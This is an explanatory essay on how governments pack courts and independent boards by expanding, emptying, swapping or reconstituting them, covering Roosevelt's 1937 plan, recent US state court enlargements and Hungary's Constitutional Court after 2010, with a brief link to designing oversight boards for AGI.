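# Board packing and restructuring to override composition rules

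## What is board packing, and why do staggered terms and balance rules not stop it?

Board packing means taking control of an independent board, commission or court by changing the rules or structure that determine who sits on it, instead of waiting for seats to fall vacant. The name comes from court-packing, which Americans long understood as adding judges to a court because of Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court. Packing is usually lawful in form. A legislature passes a statute, or a governing party with enough votes amends the constitution, and a body that used to rule against the government stops doing so.

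Legislatures create independent bodies to keep certain decisions, such as how to run the next election or police stock exchanges, away from whoever won the last election. Some countries also have a judicial council, which selects, promotes or disciplines judges and is usually made up of both judges and political appointees. Anyone designing an oversight board for artificial general intelligence (AGI) faces the same problem. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the board would have authority over its development or use in a state project, an international project or a company.

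### What composition rules do

A body's composition rules set how many members it has, who appoints them, for how long, and with what party or institutional balance. Staggered terms end in different years so that no single appointer can fill most seats at once. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, has five commissioners with five-year terms, and one term ends each June. Staggering depends on each member's mandate, which is the fixed term and the right to complete it. It also depends on when a successor's term begins. If a successor always started a new full term, members could resign together just before a friendly president left office and let that president make a set of long appointments. A federal court prevented this at the US Commission on Civil Rights by ruling that a term there runs from the date the predecessor's term expired, and the Justice Department's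 Office of Legal Counsel followed that ruling in *Terms of Members of the Civil Rights Commission*.

A partisan-balance rule limits how many members may belong to one party. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) trace the American rules to at least 1882, when Congress set up a five-member commission to enforce anti-polygamy law in Utah and allowed no more than three members from one party. More than half of federal multimember agencies now have such a rule. Most cap each party at a bare majority, but a handful, including the Federal Election Commission, have an even number of seats and cap each party at half.

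Shared appointment divides the choice of members among several offices. The president picks four of the eight members of the Civil Rights Commission, and House and Senate leaders pick two each. For other boards, the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them.

Balance rules constrain a president who is filling vacancies more than their critics long supposed. Critics said presidents would comply on paper by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donations to estimate the views of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. The critics' complaint had some force until the early 1990s. From the mid-1990s, appointees from the other party did hold different views from the president who chose them, apparently because few liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats were left to choose. Feinstein and Hemel found no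 reported case of a president exceeding the cap on members from one party outright.

But these rules bind only the person who fills a seat, not the legislature that decides how many seats there are. A statute that staggers terms has the same legal rank as any later statute, so the legislature can pass a new one to remove the staggering. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes Congress as the primary architect of executive agencies, free to abolish them, reorganize them or split their powers among others. Congress has at times lent presidents part of this power as reorganization authority, which lets them restructure agencies through plans that Congress considers under a fast-track procedure.

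Composition rules can be entrenched, meaning made harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or another body's consent. But a government that meets the requirement can still change the rules. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary had the supermajority, and used it to amend the constitution and create four new seats on the Constitutional Court.

### Expanding, emptying and swapping

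*Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) gives the fullest classification of these moves, drawing on cases from around the world, mostly since the Second World War. It defines court-packing as an irregular change that someone actively makes to the composition of an existing court, and that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. The paper covers supreme and constitutional courts, but the three strategies it identifies also apply to boards.

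Expanding a court or board adds friendly members to the sitting ones. President Carlos Menem of Argentina expanded his country's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, and Hugo Chávez expanded Venezuela's from twenty to thirty-two. This is the most common strategy, perhaps because sitting judges lose influence but keep their jobs, which makes it look compatible with the rule of law.

Emptying removes hostile members without replacing them. A legislature can cut the number of seats, as Argentina's rulers did in 1950 and 1966. An official who shares in appointments can temporarily get the same result by not nominating anyone. Václav Klaus, as Czech president, declined to put forward candidates for the Constitutional Court, and between 2003 and 2005 the court could barely function. This is a drawback of shared appointment, since each office that takes part in filling a seat can also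 keep it empty.

Swapping replaces hostile members with friendly ones while the size stays the same. Lowering the retirement age can remove many members at once; Hungary's cut from seventy to sixty-two opened 274 judicial posts. Swaps can also happen one at a time, when a judge agrees to leave in return for an attractive job or pension, which Kosař and Šipulová call a golden parachute.

### The arithmetic of control

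Suppose a board has *n* members, and someone who wants control of it (call this person the attacker) can count on *a* of them. The attacker's margin is the number of allies minus the number of everyone else:

margin = *a* − (*n* − *a*) = 2*a* − *n*

If *a* of a board's *n* seats are friendly, the margin is 2*a* − *n*, and a positive margin is a majority. Adding a friendly seat or removing a hostile one raises the margin by one. Replacing a hostile member with a friendly one raises it by two, because *a* rises by one while *n* stays the same.

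Take a board of nine, with one vacancy a year and three allies. The margin is −3, and the attacker needs +1.

| Route | What it takes | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 3 of 9 | −3 |
| Expanding | 4 seats added | 7 of 13 | +1 |
| Emptying | 4 seats removed | 3 of 5 | +1 |
| Swapping | 2 members replaced | 5 of 9 | +1 |
| Waiting | 2 to 5 years of vacancies | 5 of 9 | +1 |

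The wait for a majority depends on whose terms end first. If the first two vacancies are in opponents' seats, the attacker has a majority in the second year. If the three allies' terms end first, the attacker spends three years refilling those seats and doesn't get a majority until the fifth year, and there may have been an election by then. Staggered terms are meant to impose this delay, and a packing statute removes the delay on the day it takes effect.

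When a board is almost evenly split, a small change can decide who controls it. In January 2017, a single resignation from Poland's fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal let the governing party appoint its eighth judge, which moved its margin from −1 to +1. An attacker may also gain from a change that leaves it in the minority. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government with five of thirteen judges that adds two, giving it seven of fifteen. If the court needs three-fifths of its members to strike down a law, the eight opposing judges could do so on the old court but would be one vote short on the new one.

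Supermajority voting also forces the attacker to change more seats, but how many more depends on the method. If our board of nine needs two-thirds to act, expansion takes nine new seats instead of four (12 of 18 votes), emptying takes five removals instead of four (3 of 4), and swapping takes three replacements instead of two (6 of 9). A voting threshold is therefore a fair defence against expansion but a poor one against emptying or swapping.

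The formula assumes that allies are reliable, which they may not be, and that the whole board decides together. Where small panels decide, *n* is the size of the panel. Chávez's twelve new judges gave him a majority in every chamber of the Venezuelan court, including the one that handled elections.

### What a party cap adds

The results in the table (7 of 13, 3 of 5 and 5 of 9) are all bare majorities, so a cap set at a bare majority permits every one of them. American statutes usually give the cap as a number ("not more than three"), so a law that enlarges the board also has to raise that number, which takes a few more words in the same bill. A law that shrinks the board may not need to change the cap at all. If Congress cut a board from nine members to five but kept a cap of five per party, one party could hold every seat.

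A bare-majority cap even makes packing easier, because it limits how many seats the attacker must gain. Feinstein and Hemel illustrate this with ordinary turnover at the SEC. Without a cap, President Obama could have filled all five seats with Democrats, and President Trump, replacing one each June from 2017, would have had to wait until June 2019 for a Republican majority. With the cap, Trump could inherit at most three Democrats and needed only one of their seats. They cite a study of twelve capped agencies, which found that a new president's party took thirteen to fourteen months on average to reach a majority, while the president needed twenty-six months to have personally appointed most of the members. Similarly, on a nine-member board split five to four between two parties, the party with four seats can gain a majority by filling two new seats (6 of 11) or replacing one opposing member.

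A rule of equal numbers is different because it bars any party from holding more than half the seats, so adding seats cannot give a party a majority. The attacker must either repeal the rule publicly or get around it by using members whose party label is true in name only.

The second course has been tried at the Civil Rights Commission, where no more than four of the eight members may belong to one party. In 2003 and 2004 two Republican members re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, for a total of six who were Republican or recently had been. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Political Balance Requirement for the Civil Rights Commission* (2004) approved the method: the president need only look at the other members' affiliation at the moment of appointing a new one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Rescind the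 OLC Opinion that Undermines the Credibility of the U.S. Commission*, objected that on this reading a president may appoint any number of members from one party, provided enough sitting members switch first. The objection seems right as a matter of logic. As a matter of practice the trick is rare. Among 216 appointments to seats closed to the president's own party, Feinstein and Hemel found seven independents, and little sign that presidents had picked them as disguised allies. (They left the Civil Rights Commission out of that count, partly because it cannot regulate anyone.)

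### Going around the seats

Kosař and Šipulová exclude some related tactics, such as abolishing a court or founding a new one, from their definition and call them court-curbing. That is reasonable for apex courts, since constitutions often name the court and make it difficult to abolish. But most boards exist only by ordinary statute, and abolishing one takes the same votes as enlarging it, so any account of boards has to include these tactics.

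Reconstitution means abolishing a body and creating a successor with similar powers and new members. It resets *n* and *a* together, so a nine-seat board with three allies can become a seven-seat board with seven allies. The legislature can also claim that it dismissed nobody, because the old offices ceased to exist. In 1969 the Egyptian government combined removals with a reorganisation of the judicial system, and 189 judges lost their posts in the reappointments that followed.

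A transfer of powers leaves the hostile majority in place but gives it less to decide. Creating a rival body has the same effect more gradually, as cases or money move to the new body. Poland's Law and Justice government did something similar inside one institution by setting up a disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court and staffing it with its own appointees. Changing who selects members is slower still. It removes no sitting member, but each later vacancy goes to the attacker's side, which gains control on a predictable schedule as the staggered terms expire.

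Finally, an attacker who wants a board to do nothing doesn't need a majority. They can cut off its money or deprive it of a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. The Bolivian president Melgarejo stopped paying the Supreme Court's salaries until every judge except the chief justice had resigned. The four-seat US Election Assistance Commission needs three commissioners to approve official actions, according to *Trump removes election commission members as 2026 midterms approach* (The News International, 2026). President Trump fired two commissioners on July 9, 2026, and after a third resigned the commission had no members, as Roll Call reported in *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026). The staff stayed, and by October the agency had kept up much of its core work, according to *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap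 it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026). Losing a quorum is therefore more likely to stop formal decisions than an agency's other work.

### Dismissal, reform and packing

Trump emptied that commission without changing its statute. Kosař and Šipulová would count abusive dismissals of judges as swapping, and a dismissal followed by a friendly appointment does swap one member for another. Dismissal is still worth distinguishing from packing because the two exploit different weaknesses. Packing changes the composition rules, while dismissal uses a power to remove people and leaves those rules in place, so the replacement must still fit under the party cap and get past the same selectors.

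On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not require the president to have cause to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will has little need to pack a commission. Packing is still useful to a legislature, to a president facing a board whose members are protected from removal, and to anyone constrained by a party cap.

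Packing is hard to distinguish from ordinary reform, because boards and courts do sometimes need more members or a retirement age. The stated reason is a poor guide, since packing can be defended on the same grounds as reform. Roosevelt said the court was inefficient, and Hungary told the EU's Court of Justice that it wanted uniform retirement ages. Timing is a better guide. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from thirteen judges in 2003 to thirty-three in 2020, a much larger increase than in most packing plans. But the increase took place under several presidents and justice ministers and needed the chief justice's consent, and Kosař and Šipulová do not count it as packing.

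A reform's effect also depends on its transitional provision, the part of the law that determines what happens to people already in office. Britain introduced a retirement age of seventy-five for judges in 1959 but applied it only to new appointees, so sitting judges kept life tenure. The last of them, Lord Denning, left in 1982 at eighty-three. Hungary's lower retirement age applied to sitting judges too, so it immediately changed who was on the bench.

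The remaining test is who gains, which can be checked by comparing the present government's margin on the day before the law takes effect with its margin on the day after. Kosař and Šipulová apply this test by effect, regardless of what the politicians intended or how the new judges later vote. A pension reform made in good faith therefore counts as packing if it removes a hostile majority. That seems acceptable because motives are hard to prove, but it means that calling a change packing does not establish that it was wrong. Tom Daly, whose framework Dixon sets out in *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, holds that some packing is justified.

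These tests can also miss packing. A delayed change looks innocent because the party that made it may be out of power when it takes effect, but a party that expects to win the next two elections can simply wait. It is also not always clear what counts as irregular, since Kosař and Šipulová include unwritten conventions among the norms a change can breach. Americans still disagree about whether a convention barred the Senate from confirming Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court weeks before the 2020 election, and whether her appointment was packing depends on the answer.

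## What did Roosevelt's 1937 court plan propose, and why did it fail?

The US Constitution creates a Supreme Court but does not set the number of justices. It leaves that to Congress, as Frost notes in *Academic highlight*, so an ordinary statute can enlarge or shrink the Court. Congress changed the number seven times between 1801 and 1869 but has not changed it since, in large part because of Franklin Roosevelt's failed attempt in 1937.

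### How the Court came to have nine seats

| Statute | Justices | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 6 | Congress set up the Court |
| 1801 | 5, from the next vacancy | Outgoing Federalists apparently wanted to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment |
| 1802 | 6 | Jefferson's side repealed the cut before any seat fell vacant |
| 1807 | 7 | New circuit for Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee |
| 1837 | 9 | More western states had joined the Union |
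| 1863 | 10 | New Pacific circuit, and an extra appointment for Abraham Lincoln |
| 1866 | 7, as seats fell vacant | Congress wanted to stop Andrew Johnson from appointing anyone |
| 1869 | 9 | Ulysses Grant, whom Congress trusted, had become president |

Accounts differ on how many of these changes were political. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), which recommended rejecting Roosevelt's bill, found that every change after John Adams left office in 1801 had administrative motives except the cut of 1866. Levy, in *Packing and Unpacking State Courts* (2020), considers more of the changes political, including the addition of a tenth seat in 1863, which let Lincoln shift the Court towards the Republican agenda.

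The committee's count was low because it included only changes that Congress had meant to influence the Court's decisions. It excluded the 1801 law because the Jeffersonians themselves said the law was meant only to stop Jefferson from replacing a dying justice. But denying a president an appointment can influence decisions, so the 1801 and 1866 laws both look like attempts at what Kosař and Šipulová call emptying. The increases of 1807 and 1837 had a practical reason, since justices then also travelled to hold trials in regional circuits, and new states meant new circuits.

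The 1869 increase is harder to classify. On February 7, 1870, the Court struck down the law that had made paper money legal tender, and on the same day Grant nominated two justices whose votes later reversed that ruling. The committee cleared Congress of packing the Court because Congress had passed the statute enlarging the Court ten months earlier and had created only one of the two vacancies. The other came from a resignation.

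### What the bill provided

In 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down several central parts of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic recovery and regulation, some by a single vote. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in November 1936, and on February 5, 1937, he sent Congress the bill that became S. 1392.

Section 1 of the bill would have required the president to appoint an additional judge, with the Senate's consent, for each federal judge who had turned seventy, had served at least ten years, and had not left within six months of meeting both conditions. The new judge would join the same court, which would keep the extra seat permanently. If the older judge died, resigned or retired before the president nominated someone, there would be no extra appointment. The bill allowed at most fifty new judges across the federal courts and at most fifteen justices on the Supreme Court.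 Six of the nine justices were over seventy, so Roosevelt could have added six at once.

The other sections were mostly about administration. Section 2 let the Chief Justice send judges to other courts around the country. Section 3 created a "proctor", an official who would track caseloads and recommend such transfers. Sections 4 and 5 covered funding and definitions, and Section 6 set the act to take effect thirty days after passage.

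The bill combined expanding with swapping. Only three of the nine justices reliably accepted the New Deal, so Roosevelt had a margin of −3. If all six older justices had stayed, six appointees would have given him nine votes of fifteen, a margin of +3. Each hostile justice who retired instead would have raised that margin by one.

In his message, Roosevelt presented the bill as a cure for slow courts, arguing that dockets were crowded and the courts needed "new blood". The Supreme Court had let private litigants bring only 108 of the 803 appeals they sought in the previous year. He was franker in a national address on March 9, when he accused the Court's majority of judging the wisdom of laws on farming and labour, and said the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself".

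### The defeat in the Senate

Ten members of the Judiciary Committee, seven of them Democrats, signed the adverse report of June 14. They rejected the efficiency argument. Only 25 of 237 federal judges were over seventy when the bill arrived, and the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for getting through their work. The number of new judges would depend on how many older ones stayed, regardless of the backlog. A lawyer with no judicial experience could join the Court a month before turning seventy and sit for ten years before the rule applied. The committee also questioned why, if Congress wanted more judges, the bill would cancel the extra appointment whenever an older judge left. It concluded that the bill was meant to force some justices out or outvote them.

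The committee then granted, for the sake of argument, that the Court had abused its power, and still opposed the bill. A later Congress could use the same procedure for opposite ends, so workers who wanted a Court that would uphold minimum wages might one day face a Court enlarged to cut them. If the justices' age was the problem, a constitutional amendment could set fixed terms or a retirement age, and would keep working after the first round of appointments. These arguments are good, and they don't depend on the committee's history of the Court's size. The committee argued less convincingly that only 64 of about 58,000 acts of Congress had been struck down since 1789, because that count treats a centrepiece of the New Deal the same as the most trivial statute.

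One signer, Carl Hatch of New Mexico, did not oppose the idea outright. He added a separate statement that amendments could turn the bill into a permanent plan for gradually renewing the courts.

By then the bill had also lost much of its purpose. In May, Willis Van Devanter, one of the four justices most hostile to the New Deal, announced that he would retire on June 2, giving Roosevelt his first vacancy. The retirement also cut the possible additions from six to five. The committee pointed out that this could produce a Court of fourteen, which might divide seven to seven, and that the Court's size would now depend on when its oldest members found it convenient to retire.

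Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, tried to save a weaker version of the plan, which raised the trigger age to seventy-five and allowed one extra justice a year, but he died on July 14. On July 22 the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. This in effect rejected the bill, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes the vote that way. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, so most of the 70 votes must have come from Roosevelt's party.

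### Did the threat change the Court's rulings?

According to the familiar account, the Court saved itself from the plan by upholding the kind of law it had been striking down. In June 1936, Justice Owen Roberts joined a five-to-four majority against New York's minimum wage for women. On March 29, 1937, he joined another in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, which upheld a nearly identical law from Washington State. Americans called this change "the switch in time that saved nine".

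Roosevelt's announcement of the plan on February 5, 1937 cannot have prompted Roberts's vote in *West Coast Hotel*, which he had cast privately in December 1936. But he voted a month after Roosevelt's landslide, so he could still have been responding to politics. The plan could also have influenced the rulings that upheld federal labour law in April and Social Security in May, since both came after the announcement.

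William Leuchtenburg, the plan's best-known historian, argued that the Court retreated largely because of the plan. Other historians think legal reasons explain the change better. Roberts had already written a 1934 opinion giving states wide power to regulate prices, and he later explained that in the New York case nobody had asked the Court to overrule its precedent against minimum wages. The Democrats' sweep in the 1934 elections had not restrained the justices, so it is not obvious why another sweep should have. The later New Deal statutes were also better drafted, and even Van Devanter voted to uphold the old-age pensions in the Social Security Act.

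According to another story, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes persuaded Roberts to change his mind during a visit in the summer of 1936. Cushman, in *The Hughes-Roberts Visit*, objects that the story rests on one interview with Roosevelt's labour secretary, Frances Perkins, and that the transcript seems to date the visit to another time.

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, used votes from the 1931 to 1940 terms to estimate how the justices' positions changed. Roberts moved sharply to the left in the 1936 term and later moved back. This sudden shift counts against a slow evolution in his views, but it does not show why he moved, because the term began in October 1936 and included both the election and the plan. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's lasting change overwhelmingly to Roosevelt's later appointees, who filled ordinary vacancies and gave him his majority.

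The bill therefore did not cause Roberts's vote in *West Coast Hotel*. It may have influenced the spring rulings, and the election may have influenced all of them, but no one has proved either effect.

### What stopped the plan

The rulings' effect on the plan is clearer than the plan's effect on the rulings. Vladeck argues in *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine* that *West Coast Hotel* removed much of the need for the plan, which made it easier for Democrats in Congress to resist, and that Roosevelt then pushed less hard. But the plan was in trouble before the ruling. Levy cites research that two-thirds of the newspapers that had endorsed Roosevelt immediately opposed the plan. The bill was already unpopular, and the rulings probably ended its chances of passing.

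An established norm against court packing only partly explains the plan's failure. Levy, drawing on the legal scholar Tara Grove, describes the norm as largely a product of 1937, because politicians of both parties came to cite Roosevelt's plan in the following decades as an example of what not to do. The Judiciary Committee appealed to tradition, but it also urged the Senate to "set a salutary precedent", which would have been unnecessary if a firm one had already existed.

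The remaining explanations are the split in Roosevelt's party and the congressional procedures that gave his opponents time. Senior members of the House Judiciary Committee kept the bill in committee, and opponents in the Senate had enough votes for a filibuster. During the five and a half months of the fight, the Court changed course, Van Devanter retired and Robinson died. A president with a more obedient party and a faster legislature might well have won.

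The Court has stayed at nine justices, although the norm against changing its size looks weaker than it did. In a 2019 Marquette Law School survey cited by Levy, 43 percent of respondents favoured a larger Court. Some Democrats now call for thirteen justices, and others want a constitutional amendment to fix the number at nine.

### Enlarging state supreme courts

State legislatures have been less restrained. Levy searched a database of state bills for proposals to resize the highest court and found more than twenty in eleven states over about a decade. The keyword search may have missed some, and Levy does not claim to have established the motive for each, but some sponsors were open about theirs. A 2007 Florida bill to expand the court from seven justices to fifteen began with a denunciation of a ruling on school vouchers. A Washington State bill would have cut the court from nine justices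 to five and made the justices draw lots in public to decide who left.

Only two proposals became law, both in 2016. Under a Republican governor, Georgia went from seven justices to nine, which turned a 4–3 majority of Democratic appointees into a 5–4 majority of Republican appointees. Arizona went from five justices to seven, but Republicans did not need the new seats for a majority because Republican governors had already appointed four of the five.

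Attempts succeeded in two of eleven states, but Levy doesn't think this shows that the norm holds, because sponsors kept trying. Arizona's law was the third attempt in five years, whereas it is hard to imagine Roosevelt trying again. The attempts clustered where one party held the legislature and the governorship, the governor appointed the justices, and the court was closely divided. The law also mattered, since nearly half the states require a constitutional amendment to change the court's size, and both successful changes needed only a statute. Public attention may matter too. *Court Reform and State Constitutions* observes that measures that would cause legal upheaval at the federal level often pass almost unnoticed in the states.

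Utah became the third state in January 2026. Republican lawmakers had lost a string of cases in the state supreme court and were preparing an appeal over a congressional map that gave Democrats a good chance of winning one of four Republican-held seats. The House voted 57 to 18 to enlarge the court from five justices to seven, according to Deseret News (2026), and Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill (SB134) the next day. KUER's *2 more justices* (2026) reported that it had taken nine working days. The law took effect at once because more than two-thirds of each chamber had approved it. Utah House Democrats (2026) said every member of their caucus had voted against it.

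As before, the stated reason was efficiency, and it was weak. Newsday reported that Chief Justice Matthew Durrant told legislators the court had "essentially no backlog" and asked for more lower-court judges instead. The sponsors then added some. Arizona's and Georgia's courts had also been enlarged, and since then Arizona's has issued slightly more rulings a year and Georgia's slightly fewer. The legislature also took the choice of chief justice away from the justices and gave it to the governor.

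Cox denied a political motive, pointing out that Republicans had made all the recent appointments. That was true, but the court had still ruled against the legislature. The redistricting decision that angered Republican leaders was unanimous, so two new votes could not have reversed it on their own.

The Senate confirmed justices for the two new seats in June, and ordinary turnover gave Cox two more appointments. One sitting justice had resigned in May and Durrant retired at the end of August. Gehrke (2026) reported in *The Republican overhaul of Utah's Supreme Court is complete* that senators confirmed both replacements on September 16. By then Cox had named five of the seven justices since October 2025, according to KSL's *Longtime judge and an attorney appointed to 2 seats*. Three of the five filled ordinary vacancies and would have been a majority on a court of five. Lawmakers could not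 have counted on that majority in January, when the enlargement guaranteed the governor two seats immediately.

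## How did Hungary take control of its Constitutional Court and independent authorities after 2010?

Hungary's government faced fewer obstacles in 2010 than Roosevelt had in 1937, when his opponents could use a second chamber, a filibuster and divisions in the majority party. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend any article of the constitution without a referendum. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the Christian Democrats, won just over half the vote and 263 of the 386 seats, more than the 258 they needed to amend the constitution, as Sobreira recounts in *How Courts Die*.

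The constitution set one higher threshold. Since 1995 it had required four-fifths of members of parliament to agree on the groundwork for any new constitution, which would have forced a government to negotiate with the opposition. But a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule, and the new majority soon did. Sobreira compares this to what Brazilian lawyers call a double revision, in which a majority first removes a limit on amendments and then makes the amendment that the limit would have stopped. Brazil's supreme court has rejected this manoeuvre, but nothing in Hungary's constitution ruled it out.

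### The Constitutional Court, step by step

The Constitutional Court opened in 1990 with unusually wide powers, and anyone could ask it to strike down a law, even one that did not affect them. Halmai (2018), in *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary*, describes how parties used to choose its eleven judges. Each party in parliament sent one member to a nominating committee, and a nominee then needed a two-thirds vote in parliament. A large party therefore could not put forward a candidate without other parties' support. The arrangement also produced deadlock, and by 2010 two seats had been empty for two years.

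The government's appointees took almost thirty-three months to become a majority.

| Date | Step | Government's appointees | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2010 | Governing parties gain control of nominations | 0 of 9 | −9 |
| July 2010 | Parliament fills the two vacancies | 2 of 11 | −7 |
| November 16, 2010 | Parliament restricts review of finance laws | 2 of 10, after a term expired | −6 |
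| June 6, 2011 | Parliament takes over the choice of the court's president | 2 of 10 | −6 |
| September 1, 2011 | Five new judges start, on a court of fifteen | 7 of 15 | −1 |
| January 1, 2012 | New constitution takes effect, with twelve-year terms | 7 of 15 | −1 |
| April 3, 2013 | An eighth appointee takes office | 8 of 15 | +1 |
| December 11, 2013 | Age limit of seventy ends | 8 of 15 | +1 |

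The amendment allocated seats on the nominating committee by each party's share of parliament, so the governing parties could nominate judges as well as elect them. President László Sólyom, who had led the court in its first years, sent the amendment back, and parliament passed it again. The committee's July 19 list, the Hungarian Parliament's *Javaslat az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak megválasztásáról* (2010), named eight candidates for the two vacancies. Parliament elected Mihály Bihari and, on July 23, István Stumpf, who had been a minister in Orbán's first government. István Balsai, who chaired the committee and signed the list, became a judge himself the following year.

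Parliament then reduced the court's powers. In July 2010 it imposed a 98 percent tax on state employees' severance pay above two million forints (about $9,000), including money they had already received. The government said its predecessor had used such payments to reward loyalists, but the tax also applied to teachers and doctors with decades of service. In October the court unanimously struck down the tax. The same day, the government proposed to stop the court from reviewing budget and tax laws unless they breached one of a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. Tax laws seldom affect those rights. The Hungarian Parliament (2010) adopted the implementing act on November 16 and applied it to cases already pending. It also re-enacted the tax, this time making it retroactive by five years.

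The judges got around the restriction once, in May 2011, when they ruled that applying the tax retroactively over five years violated human dignity. They still let the tax apply from the start of 2010. The new constitution kept the restriction for as long as state debt exceeded half of GDP, and Hungary had no prospect of reducing its debt to that level soon.

Parliament adopted a new constitution on April 18, 2011. It raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen and lengthened new judges' terms from nine years to twelve, with no re-election. The new constitution would not take effect until January 2012, so in June the majority amended the old one to bring these changes forward and elected five judges, four to the new seats and one to a seat that had been vacant since October 2010.

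The June amendment also ended the judges' right to elect their own president every three years. Parliament would now choose the president from among the judges by a two-thirds vote, for the rest of that judge's term. Gárdos-Orosz explains in *Alkotmánybíróság 2010–2015* that the president breaks ties, sets the agenda and decides which judge drafts each ruling. The change had little effect at first, because parliament kept Péter Paczolay, a judge from the consensus era. Sobreira credits Paczolay with building alliances that defeated the government on several important laws.

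The government had seven of the court's fifteen judges, one short of a majority. In February 2013 László Salamon, who had chaired parliament's constitutional committee for the governing party, replaced Bihari, which left the count unchanged. On April 3 Imre Juhász replaced a judge chosen under the old system, giving the government its majority. Eight months later parliament abolished the age limit for constitutional judges, so someone elected at sixty-eight could serve until eighty. The same parliamentary majority had lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges in 2011.

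The Constitutional Court also received fewer challenges to parliament's laws. From 2012 citizens could no longer challenge a law unless it personally affected them, and parliament discarded several hundred such petitions that people had already filed. The government, the ombudsman or a quarter of parliament could still bring such a challenge. But the democratic opposition could reach a quarter only by allying with the far-right party Jobbik, so in 2012 only the ombudsman used the procedure. In return, citizens gained the right to complain to the Constitutional Court about individual court judgments. These complaints came to dominate its work and shifted much of its attention from parliament to the ordinary courts.

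### The government's reasons

According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Comments on the Response of the Hungarian Government* (2012), the government argued that enlarging the court and banning re-election both guaranteed judges' independence, and that the rules for electing judges had not changed. The last claim was false, since parliament had rewritten the nomination rule in 2010. Adding seats does not protect independence when one party fills all of them. The ban on re-election does, because a judge who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please the people who decide on reappointments. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's members on constitutional law, also favoured the ban.

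The case for limiting the court's powers changed over time. According to Gárdos-Orosz, the explanatory note to the 2010 bill said that broad review had suited the transition from communism but that a settled democracy no longer needed it. By 2012 the government was citing the need to protect the country's economic balance. The Venice Commission accepted in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) that limiting debt was a legitimate aim, but objected that the restriction made this aim look important enough to pursue through unconstitutional laws. The Commission's argument seems stronger, because a court that can review a budget can still uphold it.

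### What changed in the court's rulings

In *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (2015), the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee selected 23 politically important decisions from the end of 2011 to the summer of 2014 and judged whether each served the government's probable interests. None of the ten decisions made before the government's appointees became a majority served those interests, compared with ten of the thirteen made afterwards. Six of the eight appointees sided with the government in more than 80 percent of the cases they took part in, while Stumpf did so in about a third.

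The eighth appointee's vote cannot explain all ten pro-government decisions. The groups' table of votes shows seven dissents in two of them, one on election posters and one on Budapest's local elections. A single vote could have changed the result only in those two. Six judges or fewer dissented in each of the other eight, so at least one judge from the old system must have voted with the majority. Seven judges also dissented in July 2012, when the court ruled against the government and annulled the lower retirement age for judges. One more judge friendly to the government would have saved the measure.

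The constitution had also changed in March 2013, shortly before Juhász took office, when parliament passed the Fourth Amendment. The amendment wrote into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down, on the definition of the family, the recognition of churches and sleeping rough. It also repealed the court's rulings from before 2012 and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. After that, even fully independent judges would have had fewer grounds to rule against the government. The three groups, all critics of the government, also chose and classified the cases themselves, so their figures cover a set of important disputes rather than all the court's decisions.

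Partisan voting also predated the packing. Szente found in *The Political Orientation of the Members* that judges between 2010 and 2014 voted fairly consistently with the side that had nominated them, left-liberal or conservative. The old nomination rule had balanced partisans more than it had produced neutral judges, and packing worked by upsetting that balance.

*Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente 2023) examines how the court behaved as the government's nominees filled it. They have held every seat since 2016. The study is based on a reading of selected rulings in politically important cases, not on a dataset or a count of wins and losses. Szente judges bias by three criteria: whether one political force can shape the court's membership on its own, whether this distorts the court in ways that legal or professional reasons cannot justify, and whether the new case law favours that force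 where it matters politically. Szente concludes that the court meets all three and identifies five ways it has helped the government.

The court has sometimes avoided deciding. When parliament passed a law that made it nearly impossible for the Central European University to operate in Hungary, the court set up a working group, then waited for a parallel case at the EU's Court of Justice. It closed the matter in 2021, after the university had moved to Vienna. The court has also reinterpreted settled concepts. It extended human dignity, long a right of individuals, to cover the traditional identity of the community they were born into. In other cases, it has upheld doubtful laws by attaching conditions to them. For example, it accepted that a minister could authorise secret surveillance without a judge's approval, provided that the minister gave reasons.

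Szente also describes rulings that annul a law but leave its victims without a remedy. The main example is the July 2012 ruling on judges' retirement, which gave the affected judges no way to return to their posts. This ruling is a poor example of how a packed court behaves, because the government's appointees did not yet have a majority and six of them dissented.

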